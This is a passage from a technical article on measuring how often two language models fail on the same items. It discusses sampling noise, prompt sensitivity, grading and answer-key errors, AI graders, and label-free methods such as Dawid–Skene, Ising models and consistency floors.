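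A small change in the arithmetic matters most when no token is close to certain. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, varied the other requests processed alongside a prompt and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted much more than those near 0 or 1. If two tokens are nearly tied, a slight shift can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed usually can't prevent this on a commercial service.

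### When to buy more draws and when to buy more items

An evaluator with a limited budget can test more items or draw more answers to each one. Wang separates the two sources of uncertainty that these reduce. *Data noise* comes from using one set of items and not another, and *prediction noise* comes from the random draws. For a single model's failure record, they add up as follows:

p_A × (1 − p_A) = variance of p_A(x) + average of p_A(x) × (1 − p_A(x))

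In the original example, where A and B both fail with probability 0.6 on the troublesome items, the variance of a single outcome is 0.1056, of which 0.0576 is data noise and 0.0480 is prediction noise. The self-correlation is the share of this variance that comes from data noise. With n items and K draws per item, the variance of the measured failure rate is (data noise + prediction noise / K) / n. Adding items therefore reduces both parts, while adding draws per item reduces only the prediction noise.

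The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for two quantities in the example.

| Test | Co-failure rate (truly 7.2%) | Difference between the failure rates (truly 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one draw per model | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 items, five draws per model | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 items, one draw per model | 0.37 | 0.44 |

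With the same number of calls, testing new items gives a more precise estimate of the co-failure rate than drawing more responses on the original 1,000 items. Even unlimited draws on those items would leave a standard error of 0.46. Extra draws work as well as new items for estimating the difference between failure rates, because the same items are hard for both models and the data noise cancels.

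This explains why Wang recommends averaging over draws even though the item accounted for most of the error in the Fermi-estimation study. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, and the prediction noise in the difference between their scores was typically larger than the data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging reduced the smallest difference a typical comparison could detect from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

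New items may also cost more than new draws, because somebody has to write them and check the answers. If preparing an item costs as much as c calls, the most precise estimate of one model's failure rate for a given budget comes from about this many draws per item:

K = √(c × prediction noise / data noise)

If preparing an item costs as much as 30 calls, the example's figures give K = √(30 × 0.0480 / 0.0576) = 5. If items cost nothing to prepare, one draw per item is best. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for models that grade answers.

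In practice, adding items often takes priority over varying the prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between items caused about 80% of the variance in a test of general knowledge. The study's planning method therefore used all 200 available items before varying the prompts.

Whatever the split between items and draws, extra draws do not count as extra items. In a typical case from Zhang and Martinez, treating ten ratings of each item as independent observations would have made standard errors about 2.7 times too small. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole items, keeping each item's draws together. To estimate the ceiling on phi, an evaluator also needs a second draw from each model on at least some items.

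## Prompts, answer formats and grading errors

Some joint failures come from the test rather than the models. An evaluator chooses how to word each question, how to extract the answer from a model's output, and which answer key to mark it against. When a fault in one of these choices affects both models on the same items, it adds joint failures that they would not share in use, while a fault that affects them on different items makes them look more independent than they are.

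### Wordings that trip one model or both

Suppose 20% of items are sensitive to wording. On each of those items, models A and B each fail under half of the possible wordings, and neither fails on any other item, so each fails on 10% of items. How often both fail depends on whether the same wordings make them fail and whether they receive the same wording.

| Wordings that trip A and B | Both fail, same wording for both | Both fail, separate random wordings |
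|---|---|---|
| The same ones | 10% | 5% |
| Unrelated ones | 5% | 5% |
| Opposite ones | 0% | 5% |

Most tests give both models the same single wording of each item. If the same wordings make A and B fail, both models fail on exactly the same items in such a test. Rewording the request before passing it to the backup would prevent half of the joint failures, but the evaluator might conclude that those items are hard.

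A *crossed design* can separate these possibilities. Every model answers every item under the same set of prompts, with several draws each time. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, analyses such designs with generalizability theory. This is a statistical method for working out how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Applied to failure records, it splits the variation into these parts:

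| Source of variation | What it means for joint failure |
|---|---|
| Item | Some items are hard for every model under every prompt, so neither rewording nor a second model helps much |
| Prompt | Some prompts make all items harder for every model |
| Model | One model fails more often overall, which changes the overlap expected by chance |
| Item and prompt | A particular wording of an item trips every model, so rewording helps but a second model doesn't |
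| Model and prompt | A prompt suits one model better than another |
| Model and item | An item is hard for one model only, so the other can catch the failure |
| Model, item and prompt | One wording of one item trips one model, so either remedy helps |
| Draw | The result changes when the same model gets the same prompt again |

An evaluator can't separate the last two rows without repeated draws. The tutorial treats models as fixed when the researcher uses a specific set, while prompts can count as a sample from a larger population. This suits a test of two chosen models because their users will word requests in ways the evaluator never tried.

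Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used a crossed design to measure how much the choice of model and prompt affects error. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, then compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in error, and much of the error was common to all the models. But noise in the estimates of pupils' learning could account for some of this shared error, as in the study of résumé ratings.

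### Why to compare models within each prompt setting

Combining results from different prompts can create a correlation that neither prompt produces. Suppose models A and B fail independently under each of two prompts, both at a rate of 5% under the first and 30% under the second. Phi is 0 under each prompt but 0.11 for the combined results, because both models fail more often under the second prompt. If B's two rates are swapped, the combined phi is −0.11.

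Averaging accuracy across prompt settings can also hide a change in which model is better. *Measured or Real?* compared small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, using four wordings and four orders of the answer options. Llama-3.2-3B was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2-1.5B with no worked examples in the prompt, but 16.6 points less accurate with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 pairs reversed in this way, and averaging still gave a single winner for 15 of them.

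The study recommends averaging over features that a published result doesn't specify, such as exact wording, and reporting separately on those it does, such as the number of worked examples. When unsure, the evaluator should keep the settings separate, which reduces statistical power somewhat but can't hide a reversal. The study applied this rule to accuracy, but the two-prompt example gives the same reason to apply it to phi.

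Describing the setting as "two worked examples" leaves out how the examples were presented, which also affected accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the researchers presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of as text before the question. Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved Llama, so they are weaker evidence about models in general than their number suggests.

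Both models also need the same prompts. In another check, the researchers compared each model with itself, using half of the wordings and option orders for one side and half for the other. The averaged comparison led to the false conclusion that one side was better in 18.7% of these splits. Keeping the two settings separate reduced this to 3.6%.

One prompt is also a poor guide to which items are hard. On ARC-Easy, item difficulty measured with a single combination of wording, option order and number of examples had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model, so at least 35% of the measured variation between items did not carry over to other combinations. If an item response model is fitted to results from one prompt, its difficulty estimates will include some of that variation.

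### How much failures depend on the prompt

The largest effects appear when evaluators also change how they score the answers. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. The accuracy of one model, gemma4-31b, ranged from 31% to 89%. On average, 85% of the answers a model got right under the reference set-up became wrong under at least one other. This is a demanding test of consistency, since a model fails it on a question by getting that question wrong under just one other set-up, but the list of questions a model fails can still depend heavily on the set-up.

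The scoring method mattered more than the prompt format or the order of the options. In 24 of the 26 set-ups, a program read the answer from the model's text. In the other two, the program picked the option to which the model gave the highest length-adjusted probability.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring of this kind. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored by probability, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of harder science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answer matched the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

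A model can have nearly the same accuracy under every prompt and still fail on somewhat different items, which is what matters for a backup. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. The marks were identical under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions overall, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

More capable models are sensitive to small prompt changes too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered prompts with changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases that kept the correct answer the same. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. A single change altered the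 ranking of models in 63% of cases.

They also split the variation in each model's results into a part due to the item and a part due to the prompt. The prompt accounted for up to half, but they ran each prompt only once, so its share includes any variation between draws. If that share really is half, a model's failures under one prompt correlate at only about 0.5 with its failures under another. Two models with identical weaknesses would then look only moderately alike if the evaluator tested them with different prompts.

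### Faults in reading the answers

An unreliable answer extractor can make two models' failures look less correlated than they are. Suppose A and B fail on exactly the same 5% of items, so their true phi is 1. If the extractor also misreads a random 5% of each model's correct answers, each recorded failure rate rises to 9.75%, but the recorded co-failure rate rises only to 5.2%, and phi falls to 0.49.

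A shared bias toward one answer has the opposite effect. Suppose two models guess on a set of claims, half of them true, and each independently answers "yes" 80% of the time. Both fail on 4% of the true claims and 64% of the false ones, or 34% of all claims. Each model fails on half the claims, so independence predicts that both will fail on 25%, and phi is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues, whose models were often biased toward "yes", measured phi on false claims alone, where the two guessing models would have a phi of 0.

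### Wrong answer keys

Even a few wrong answer keys can make independent models look correlated. Suppose models A and B each fail on 5% of items, independently of each other, and 2% of items have a wrong key. If neither model's answer ever matches a wrong key, the grader marks both models as failing on all of those items.

- Recorded failure rate of each model: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069
- Recorded co-failure rate: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² = 0.0225
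- Rate expected under independence: 0.069² = 0.0048

Phi is (0.0225 − 0.0048) / (0.069 × 0.931), or 0.28, although the models' real failures are independent. With k for the share of wrong keys and q for each model's true failure rate, the general formula is:

phi = k × (1 − q) / (k + (1 − k) × q)

As q falls towards zero, phi rises towards 1. The table keeps 2% of keys wrong and changes only how good the models are.

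| True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Phi | Recorded probability that B fails when A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% | 0.07 | 27% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 0.28 | 33% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.66 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.95 | 95% |

Better models therefore look more correlated even when their real failures are independent in every row. They also seem to share wrong answers, because two correct models usually give the same answer and both are marked wrong. When the true failure rate is 5%, about 80% of the recorded joint failures are items that both models answered correctly, and this share rises to 98% when the true failure rate is 1%.

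This could explain part of the trend that Kim et al. and Goel et al. found, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. It probably doesn't explain most of the trend, because many of the models on those leaderboards failed well over 20% of questions, and wrong keys have little effect on phi at such high failure rates. Wrong keys are a much more serious problem for studies of the newest models, which may have few real failures left.

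Programming benchmarks have errors equivalent to wrong answer keys. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether models can make changes to real software, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated check flagged 200 tasks, and human reviewers identified 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions from every model. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. These weak tests hide joint failures, because two models that omit the same untested part are both recorded as succeeding.

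### Seventeen questions that seemed to defeat every model

Grading errors can greatly distort a measure of joint failure, as they did in results Chen reported in June 2026. All 67 models appeared to fail the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. That was more than the one-factor copula predicted, and at the time the excess seemed to show a weakness common to all the models.

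By September, an audit had traced all 17 to problems with the evaluation. According to Chen's updated project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), grading defects caused 16 and a truncated answer caused one. Some reference answers were in a form that no response could match, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²". The corrected count is 0 of 330.

The grading errors went beyond the 17 questions. In June, the best model scored 83.6% (276 of 330). After the audit, the best model scored 98.8% (326). The original grading must therefore have rejected many correct answers on questions that at least one other model passed. Chen had warned in the June paper that the grader was sensitive to how it extracted answers and could mildly penalise wordy models, but the correction was large.

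Extracting answers to these problems was known to be difficult. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had found that the parser from a later dataset handled different formats and mathematical notations much more reliably than the one from the original MATH paper.

The recorded data did show an excess over the copula, but the grader caused it. When a grader rejects every possible answer to a question, the results look the same as when no model can solve it. Chen's proof that pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-wrong rate still holds because it doesn't depend on these results, but the mathematics test is no longer an example of models sharing a weakness that the correlations missed.

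The audit also overturned a finding about answer formats. In June, Chen had taken science questions from GPQA Diamond, removed the answer options, and asked 18 models to answer freely. A panel of five language models judged the answers. All 18 models failed on 10 of 79 questions, although none of the same questions had been missed by every model in multiple-choice form. Chen concluded that open-ended answers caused the joint failures.

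Most of those ten questions could not be answered without their options. For example, "Which of these compounds is the most acidic?" has no definite answer without the list of compounds. Chen then screened out such questions, using criteria fixed before collecting new data, and kept 54. In both formats, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, and accuracy changed little when the options were removed.

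The result still depends on how many judges must accept an answer. If all five must, all the models fail together on 4 of the 54 questions. Under the majority rule there are no joint failures, though with only 54 questions the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The revised test therefore does not support the claim that free answers cause joint failure, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect.

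The same thing happened with competition programming. In June, 18 models had all failed on 5 of 63 problems. Some problems accept several correct outputs, and once Chen used checkers that allowed for this, every problem was solved by at least one model. Across all the tests, the only question that every model still failed was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, and raters who did not know the results considered that question ambiguous.

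After the audit, at least one model was right on each of the 330 mathematics problems, although the true rate at which every model fails could still be about 1%. The group is now limited by the difficulty of knowing which model to trust. But the best single model was already so accurate that choosing perfectly could have gained only 1.2 percentage points.

### Tests that go out of date

As models improve, a benchmark yields fewer failures to compare. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% and o3 at 99.2%, which is three and four failures in 500 problems. If the failures were independent, the two models would share 0.024 on average. One wrong answer in the key could cause both models to be marked wrong on the same problem, and that single shared failure would be about 42 times the expected number.

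Leaked questions change which items a model fails. In the earlier test, 10% of items are hard, each model fails half of those and 1% of the rest, and two models fail together on 2.5% of items. If the hard questions and their answers have spread online, and A has memorised one half of them while B has memorised the other half, the two models now fail together on only about 0.01% of items. That is less than a tenth of the rate expected if their failures were independent, so they look like an ideal pair, but on new questions they would still fail together 2.5% of the time.

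If both models have memorised the same half of the questions, the measured co-failure rate falls to 1.3%. Leakage can therefore make joint failure look rarer whether or not the models memorised the same questions. Models can also memorise mistakes in the answer key, and a model that often reproduces those mistakes has probably seen the test.

Providers also update models, sometimes without changing the name customers use. An update can change the measures of dependence without changing how useful a model is as a backup. In the original four-cell table, an update that corrected the 40 errors only B made would halve B's failure rate and raise phi from 0.39 to 0.61. B would still fail on 40% of the items A gets wrong, so it would be as useful a backup for A as before.

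A dated version number, such as the gpt-5-2025-08-07 that Romanou and colleagues report, shows which model an estimate describes. If B changes and A does not, an evaluator can keep A's old results and rerun only B on the same items with the same prompts.

### Checks before reporting dependence

Reading the items that every model missed is the most valuable check, and it is quick because there are usually few. If 2% of answer keys are wrong and only 0.1% of correctly keyed items are missed by every model, about 95% of the items every model misses will have wrong keys. That share grows as the models get stronger. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that popular open models are unlikely to solve even in 1,024 attempts, and building the set exposed several faults in automatic answer checking for the same reason.

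The reader needs the models' full outputs as well as the marks. If most models gave the same answer and it differs from the key, someone should solve the problem again to check the key. Empty, truncated or unreadable outputs need a separate count. They are failures for someone who will use the models with the same settings, but they are weak evidence about whether the models share gaps in knowledge.

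On multiple-choice tests, this check can miss errors in the answer key. In a large group of models, a weak one will usually pick the wrongly keyed option by luck, so the item won't be among those that every model missed. Evaluators should therefore also read items that the strongest models fail and weaker ones pass. Reading a sample of items that every model passed can reveal tests that are too lenient.

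Evaluators should set the rules for removing items before they see how removals affect the result. An evaluator who looks for reasons to remove an item only when both models fail it will make any pair of models look more independent. Correcting an item's answer key is better than deleting the item, but the evaluator must then regrade every model's answers, including those the old key marked as right.

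Evaluators should then report the co-failure rate both overall and for each prompt setting, using the same prompts for both models. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports the worst, original and best accuracy across rewordings that keep a problem's meaning, and evaluators could give the same three figures for joint failure. If the highest joint failure rate would make the backup unacceptable, the average is not enough to justify relying on the backup.

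## Open-ended outputs and missing ground truth

All the measures so far need someone to mark each output right or wrong. Without an answer key, an evaluator can see only whether two models agree, and can infer very little from that about how often both fail.

### Agreement leaves joint failure open

Suppose models A and B give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items and agree on 900. On each of the other 100, exactly one model is wrong. Both columns of the table are consistent with these verdicts.

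| | Rarely wrong together | Often wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 897 | 600 |
| Only A wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Only B wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 300 |
| Each model's failure rate | 5.3% | 35% |
| Probability that B fails when A fails | 5.7% | 86% |
| Phi | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Both models are wrong on 0.3% of items in one column and on 30% in the other, so B is a good backup in the first case and nearly useless in the second. Every verdict can be the same in both cases, because they differ only in the correct answers to 297 of the items on which the models agree, so collecting more verdicts would not show which case holds.

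For yes-or-no items, knowing each model's failure rate would settle the matter:

p_AB = (p_A + p_B − disagreement rate) / 2

Adding the two failure rates counts each joint failure twice and each disagreement once, so subtracting the disagreement rate and halving the result gives the joint failure rate. In the first column, this is (0.053 + 0.053 − 0.100) / 2 = 0.003. But measuring the failure rates requires knowing the correct answers, and the result is sensitive to errors in those rates. Overestimating both by one percentage point would raise the joint failure rate from 0.3% to 1.3%.

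### What counts as a failure

An essay, a plan or a piece of advice has no single correct answer, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for failure.

The easiest rule to apply counts an output as a failure if it violates a requirement, for example if a plan exceeds its budget or a summary contradicts the article it summarises. This rule restores the four-cell table, but an essay can meet every requirement and still be poor. Two models can also fail together by violating different requirements, so it is useful to record each requirement separately.

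Another rule counts an output as a failure if its score is below a threshold, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The co-failure rate depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold makes both models fail more often, even though their outputs and scores stay the same.

A majority of human raters can also decide whether an output fails. In its test of toxicity judgements, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators did. The number of raters matters when people disagree. If 40% of people would reject a piece of advice, a majority of three random raters will reject it 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 will reject it 15% of the time. If the same few people rate both models' outputs, an unusually strict group may fail both, which adds joint failures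 caused by the choice of raters rather than by the models.

The last possibility is to wait for the outcome and count a plan as a failure if the project misses its deadline. But a sound plan can fail through bad luck, and people can usually follow only one model's plan, so nobody learns how the other would have turned out. Outcomes work better for judging forecasts, because whether the event happens doesn't depend on which forecast people believe.

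### Similar text is a different quantity

Researchers can measure how similar two outputs are without deciding whether either has failed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

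As with the answers about Australia's capital, these scores do not show whether either model failed. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, but neither failed if the motto suits the page.

Whether similarity between outputs matters depends on how failure is defined. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Someone who wants a clear metaphor would accept most of them. But if someone wants an original metaphor and counts every river comparison as a failure, two responses picked at random would both fail about 65% of the time.

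The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, compared with 0.11 for responses to different requests. The least similar pairs of models in the original study therefore scored about as high as responses that express different ideas. There is still some convergence, since repeated responses from one model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as responses with different ideas. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests are.

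### Inferring error rates from agreement

The Dawid–Skene method, which Kohli tried on the panel of nine judges, dates from 1979. It is a *latent-class* method, meaning it treats the correct answer as a hidden category. An analyst first guesses each item's answer, perhaps from the majority verdict, and uses the guesses to estimate each model's error rates. The analyst then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

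A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose each model is equally likely to be wrong whether the correct answer is yes or no. If failures are independent, two models agree with probability:

agreement = (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

This rearranges to:

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2p_A) × (1 − 2p_B)

Three models give three such equations, one for each pair, enough to solve for three failure rates. If every pair agrees on 90% of items, then (1 − 2p)² = 0.8. Assuming the models are better than chance, p is 5.3%, and any two of them fail together on 0.28% of items.

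That nearly matches the favourable column of the table, but the method produces this result by assuming independence in the term p_A × p_B. Suppose the unfavourable column is true, and a third model agrees with each of the others on 900 items and is wrong on the same 300. The pattern of agreement is unchanged, so the method still estimates a failure rate of 5.3% when the true rate is 35%.

Gorbett and colleagues found failures of this kind in practice. The rate of errors shared by two models should not exceed the lower of their estimated error rates. For text outputs, the actual shared error rate exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 comparisons, including 51 of 78 on film reviews.

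### What dependence-aware methods add

Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the independence assumption by using an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. With v_j equal to 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the correct answer, is proportional to:

exp(sum of h_j × v_j + sum over pairs of W_jk × v_j × v_k)

Here h_j reflects how readily judge j votes yes, and a positive W_jk makes judges j and k more likely to vote yes together. Both parameters can differ depending on whether an item's correct answer is yes or no. Setting every W_jk to zero brings back Dawid and Skene's assumption.

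In this approach, the way judges agree is itself evidence. In an invented example, two judges vote as follows:

| Votes | When the answer is no | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 60% | 10% |
| One yes, one no | 10% | 70% |
| Both yes | 30% | 20% |

Two judges each vote yes on 55% of the "yes" items and 35% of the "no" items, so each alone is better than chance. An analyst who assumes independence expects both to vote yes on 30% of the "yes" items (0.55²) and 12% of the "no" items (0.35²), and concludes that when both vote yes, the answer is probably yes. The actual rates are 20% of the "yes" items and 30% of the "no" items, so no is more likely if both answers are equally common. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a similar case in which the majority of three judges is wrong.

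They tested the method with six AI judges and used human labels only to check the results. The method was right on 90% of judgements about whether a passage answered a question, 79% of those about toxicity and 68% of those about summaries. A weighted vote that assumed independence scored 82%, 72% and 61%.

Better combined verdicts do not show that the method can recover the co-failure rate. Without labels, the method must estimate many more quantities from the same votes. With three judges, the full model has 13 unknowns, but the frequencies of the possible vote patterns give only seven independent numbers. With five judges, there are 31 of each, but a unique answer is still not guaranteed. The same problem occurs with medical tests. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, report that adding dependence between tests to the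 model left too little information for a unique estimate. An analyst can reduce the number of unknowns by deciding in advance which tests are dependent, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that this requires knowledge of how the tests work.

For repeated ratings from one model, Zhang and Martinez add one unknown, the correlation between ratings of the same item. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the human-labelled value in 19 of 21 settings, while intervals that assumed independence contained it in none. The correction works less well when ratings are highly correlated. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 and ten ratings per item, it still underestimated the total error rate, giving about 0.15 when the true value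 was 0.25.

Even a wrong assumption of independence may be better than trusting a single imperfect judge. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### AI graders that share the error

An evaluator who uses a language model's grades as ground truth treats an imperfect test as if it were perfect. The resulting error is greatest when the grader makes the same mistakes as the models it grades.

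Suppose an AI grader marks the outputs in the original four-cell table. It makes many of the same mistakes that the two models share, so it passes both outputs on 24 of the 40 joint failures. It detects 90% of the failures that only one model makes.

| | True count | Grader's count |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 40 | 16 |
| Only A fails | 60 | 54 |
| Only B fails | 40 | 36 |
| Neither fails | 860 | 894 |

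The grader puts only 34 of 1,000 items in the wrong row, but 24 of them are joint failures. The measured co-failure rate falls from 4.0% to 1.6%, phi from 0.39 to 0.22, and the probability that B fails when A fails from 40% to 23%. A grader can also make the opposite error if it penalizes a style that both models use, because it will then fail good outputs from both, much as a wrong answer key does.

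Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, propose a way to find judges that share errors with the models they mark. They test models on questions with known answers and give more weight to joint failures on easy questions, which difficulty is less likely to explain. Their index for models A and B is the average over questions of:

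(1 − d)^w × (J − p_A(d) × p_B(d))

The difficulty d is the share of other models that fail the question, and J is 1 if A and B both fail and 0 otherwise. A and B fail questions of that difficulty with probabilities p_A(d) and p_B(d), and w controls how much easy questions count.

With w = 1 and 16 other models, a joint failure by A and B contributes 0.94 × (1 − 0.0025) = 0.94 if one of the 16 fails the question and A and B each have a 5% chance of failing at that difficulty. It contributes only 0.25 × (1 − 0.49) = 0.13 if 12 of the 16 fail and A and B each have a 70% chance. One drawback is that the index gives little weight to a mistake common to nearly all models, because such a mistake looks like difficulty.

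Kuai and colleagues calculated the index for 18 models and then had three of them judge the others' answers to different questions. Judges tended to be too generous to models with which they had a high index. The rank correlation was 0.51 on multiple-choice questions in other subjects and 0.44 on mathematics problems. Without the extra weight for easy questions, the correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.03. The mathematics result was statistically significant only at w = 1.

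Their measure of generosity also depends on the judged model's accuracy. It compares the share of one model's accepted answers that are correct with the same share across all models. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Of the answers it accepts, 96% are correct if the model is right 90% of the time, but 82% are correct if the model is right 60% of the time. The judge would therefore seem to favour the weaker model even though it treats both alike.

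Kuai and colleagues also used the index to weight the three judges' votes, which raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so the index added almost nothing. It may still help an evaluator choose a grader for essays, if models that make the same mistakes on questions with known answers also do so on essays.

AI graders may also be less reliable where people's opinions differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. AI graders' scores followed the average human rating less closely when the raters disagreed, and also when the responses were of similar quality. The second result is partly to be expected, since small differences in quality are harder for any grader to detect.

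### Counting shared contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without knowing any correct answers, that two models share some errors. They pair each claim with its complement, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the evaluator can't tell which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the true rate of shared error must be at least that high.

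In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the evaluator can certify the shared errors without labels. In the other 4, at least one model does not accept the true claim, and the verdicts look like agreement on the truth. The real rate of shared error is therefore 10%, while the floor is 6%.

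The verdicts also set a very loose upper limit on the shared error rate. Suppose that on another 80 pairs both models accept only the true claim. They then accept a claim in common on 90 pairs, and the evaluator can't rule out that this claim is false every time. The shared error rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't narrow this range.

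A model that always accepts exactly one claim in each pair never contradicts itself. When it is wrong, it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, but its verdict would look the same if the claim it accepted were true. If either of two models behaves this way, their floor is zero, however many errors they share.

The proportion of shared errors that the floor certifies therefore depends on how the models tend to answer. For text outputs, it certified 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, but largely because the models answered yes too readily. When the researchers corrected for this, the range fell to 30% to 78%. They also tested probes of the models' internal activity, trained on both claims in each pair. On one set of reading questions, the floor certified only 5% of the probes' shared errors, and in 73% of those errors, both probes judged both claims in the pair wrongly.

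An evaluator could apply the method to open-ended work by asking two AI graders whether a summary contradicts its source and, separately, whether it is free of contradictions. This tests for errors shared by the graders, not by the models that wrote the summaries. The method also requires that exactly one claim in each pair be true. A mediocre essay might reasonably count as both persuasive and unpersuasive, so a grader that accepted both descriptions would not clearly be wrong.

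### Detecting which agreements are wrong

The floor shows that shared errors exist but does not identify most of them. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' internal activity to rank the claims both had accepted, from most to least likely to be a shared error. They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a random shared error above a random correct agreement, so guessing would score 0.5.

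| Method | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector trained on other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The drop in performance on unseen datasets matters most, because someone without correct answers for their own data has to train the detector on other data. Performance there was also uneven, and with mass-mean probes the ranking was worse than guessing in 67 of 428 comparisons. Flagging claims on which either probe was unsure worked better on new data and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

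A detector that used only one model's internal activity did as well as one that used both. The detectors therefore seem to find claims that a model is likely to get wrong, rather than anything specific to two models being wrong together. They also need access to a model's internal activity, which most commercial providers don't offer.

### Checking items on which the models agree

For yes-or-no verdicts, sending human reviewers only the disagreements saves money but misses every shared error. In the example at the start of this section, reviewers who labelled all 100 disagreements would find A wrong on 50 and B wrong on 50, whether both models were wrong on 3 other items or on 300.

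Medical researchers have made the same mistake when evaluating a new test against an imperfect older one, by rechecking only the patients on whom the two tests disagreed. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) calls this "discrepant resolution" and describes it as the traditional approach. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives special attention to its problems. A later review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, says it is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

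The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the items on which the models agree. For yes-or-no verdicts:

co-failure rate = agreement rate × share of sampled agreements that are wrong

If reviewers label 100 of the 900 agreed items, they should find about 33 errors in the unfavourable case and most likely none in the favourable one. So a modest sample is enough to tell a co-failure rate of 0.3% from one of 30%. Showing that co-failure is rare takes a larger sample, because finding no errors in 100 agreed items is still consistent with a rate of up to 2.7%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 540 agreed items with no errors.

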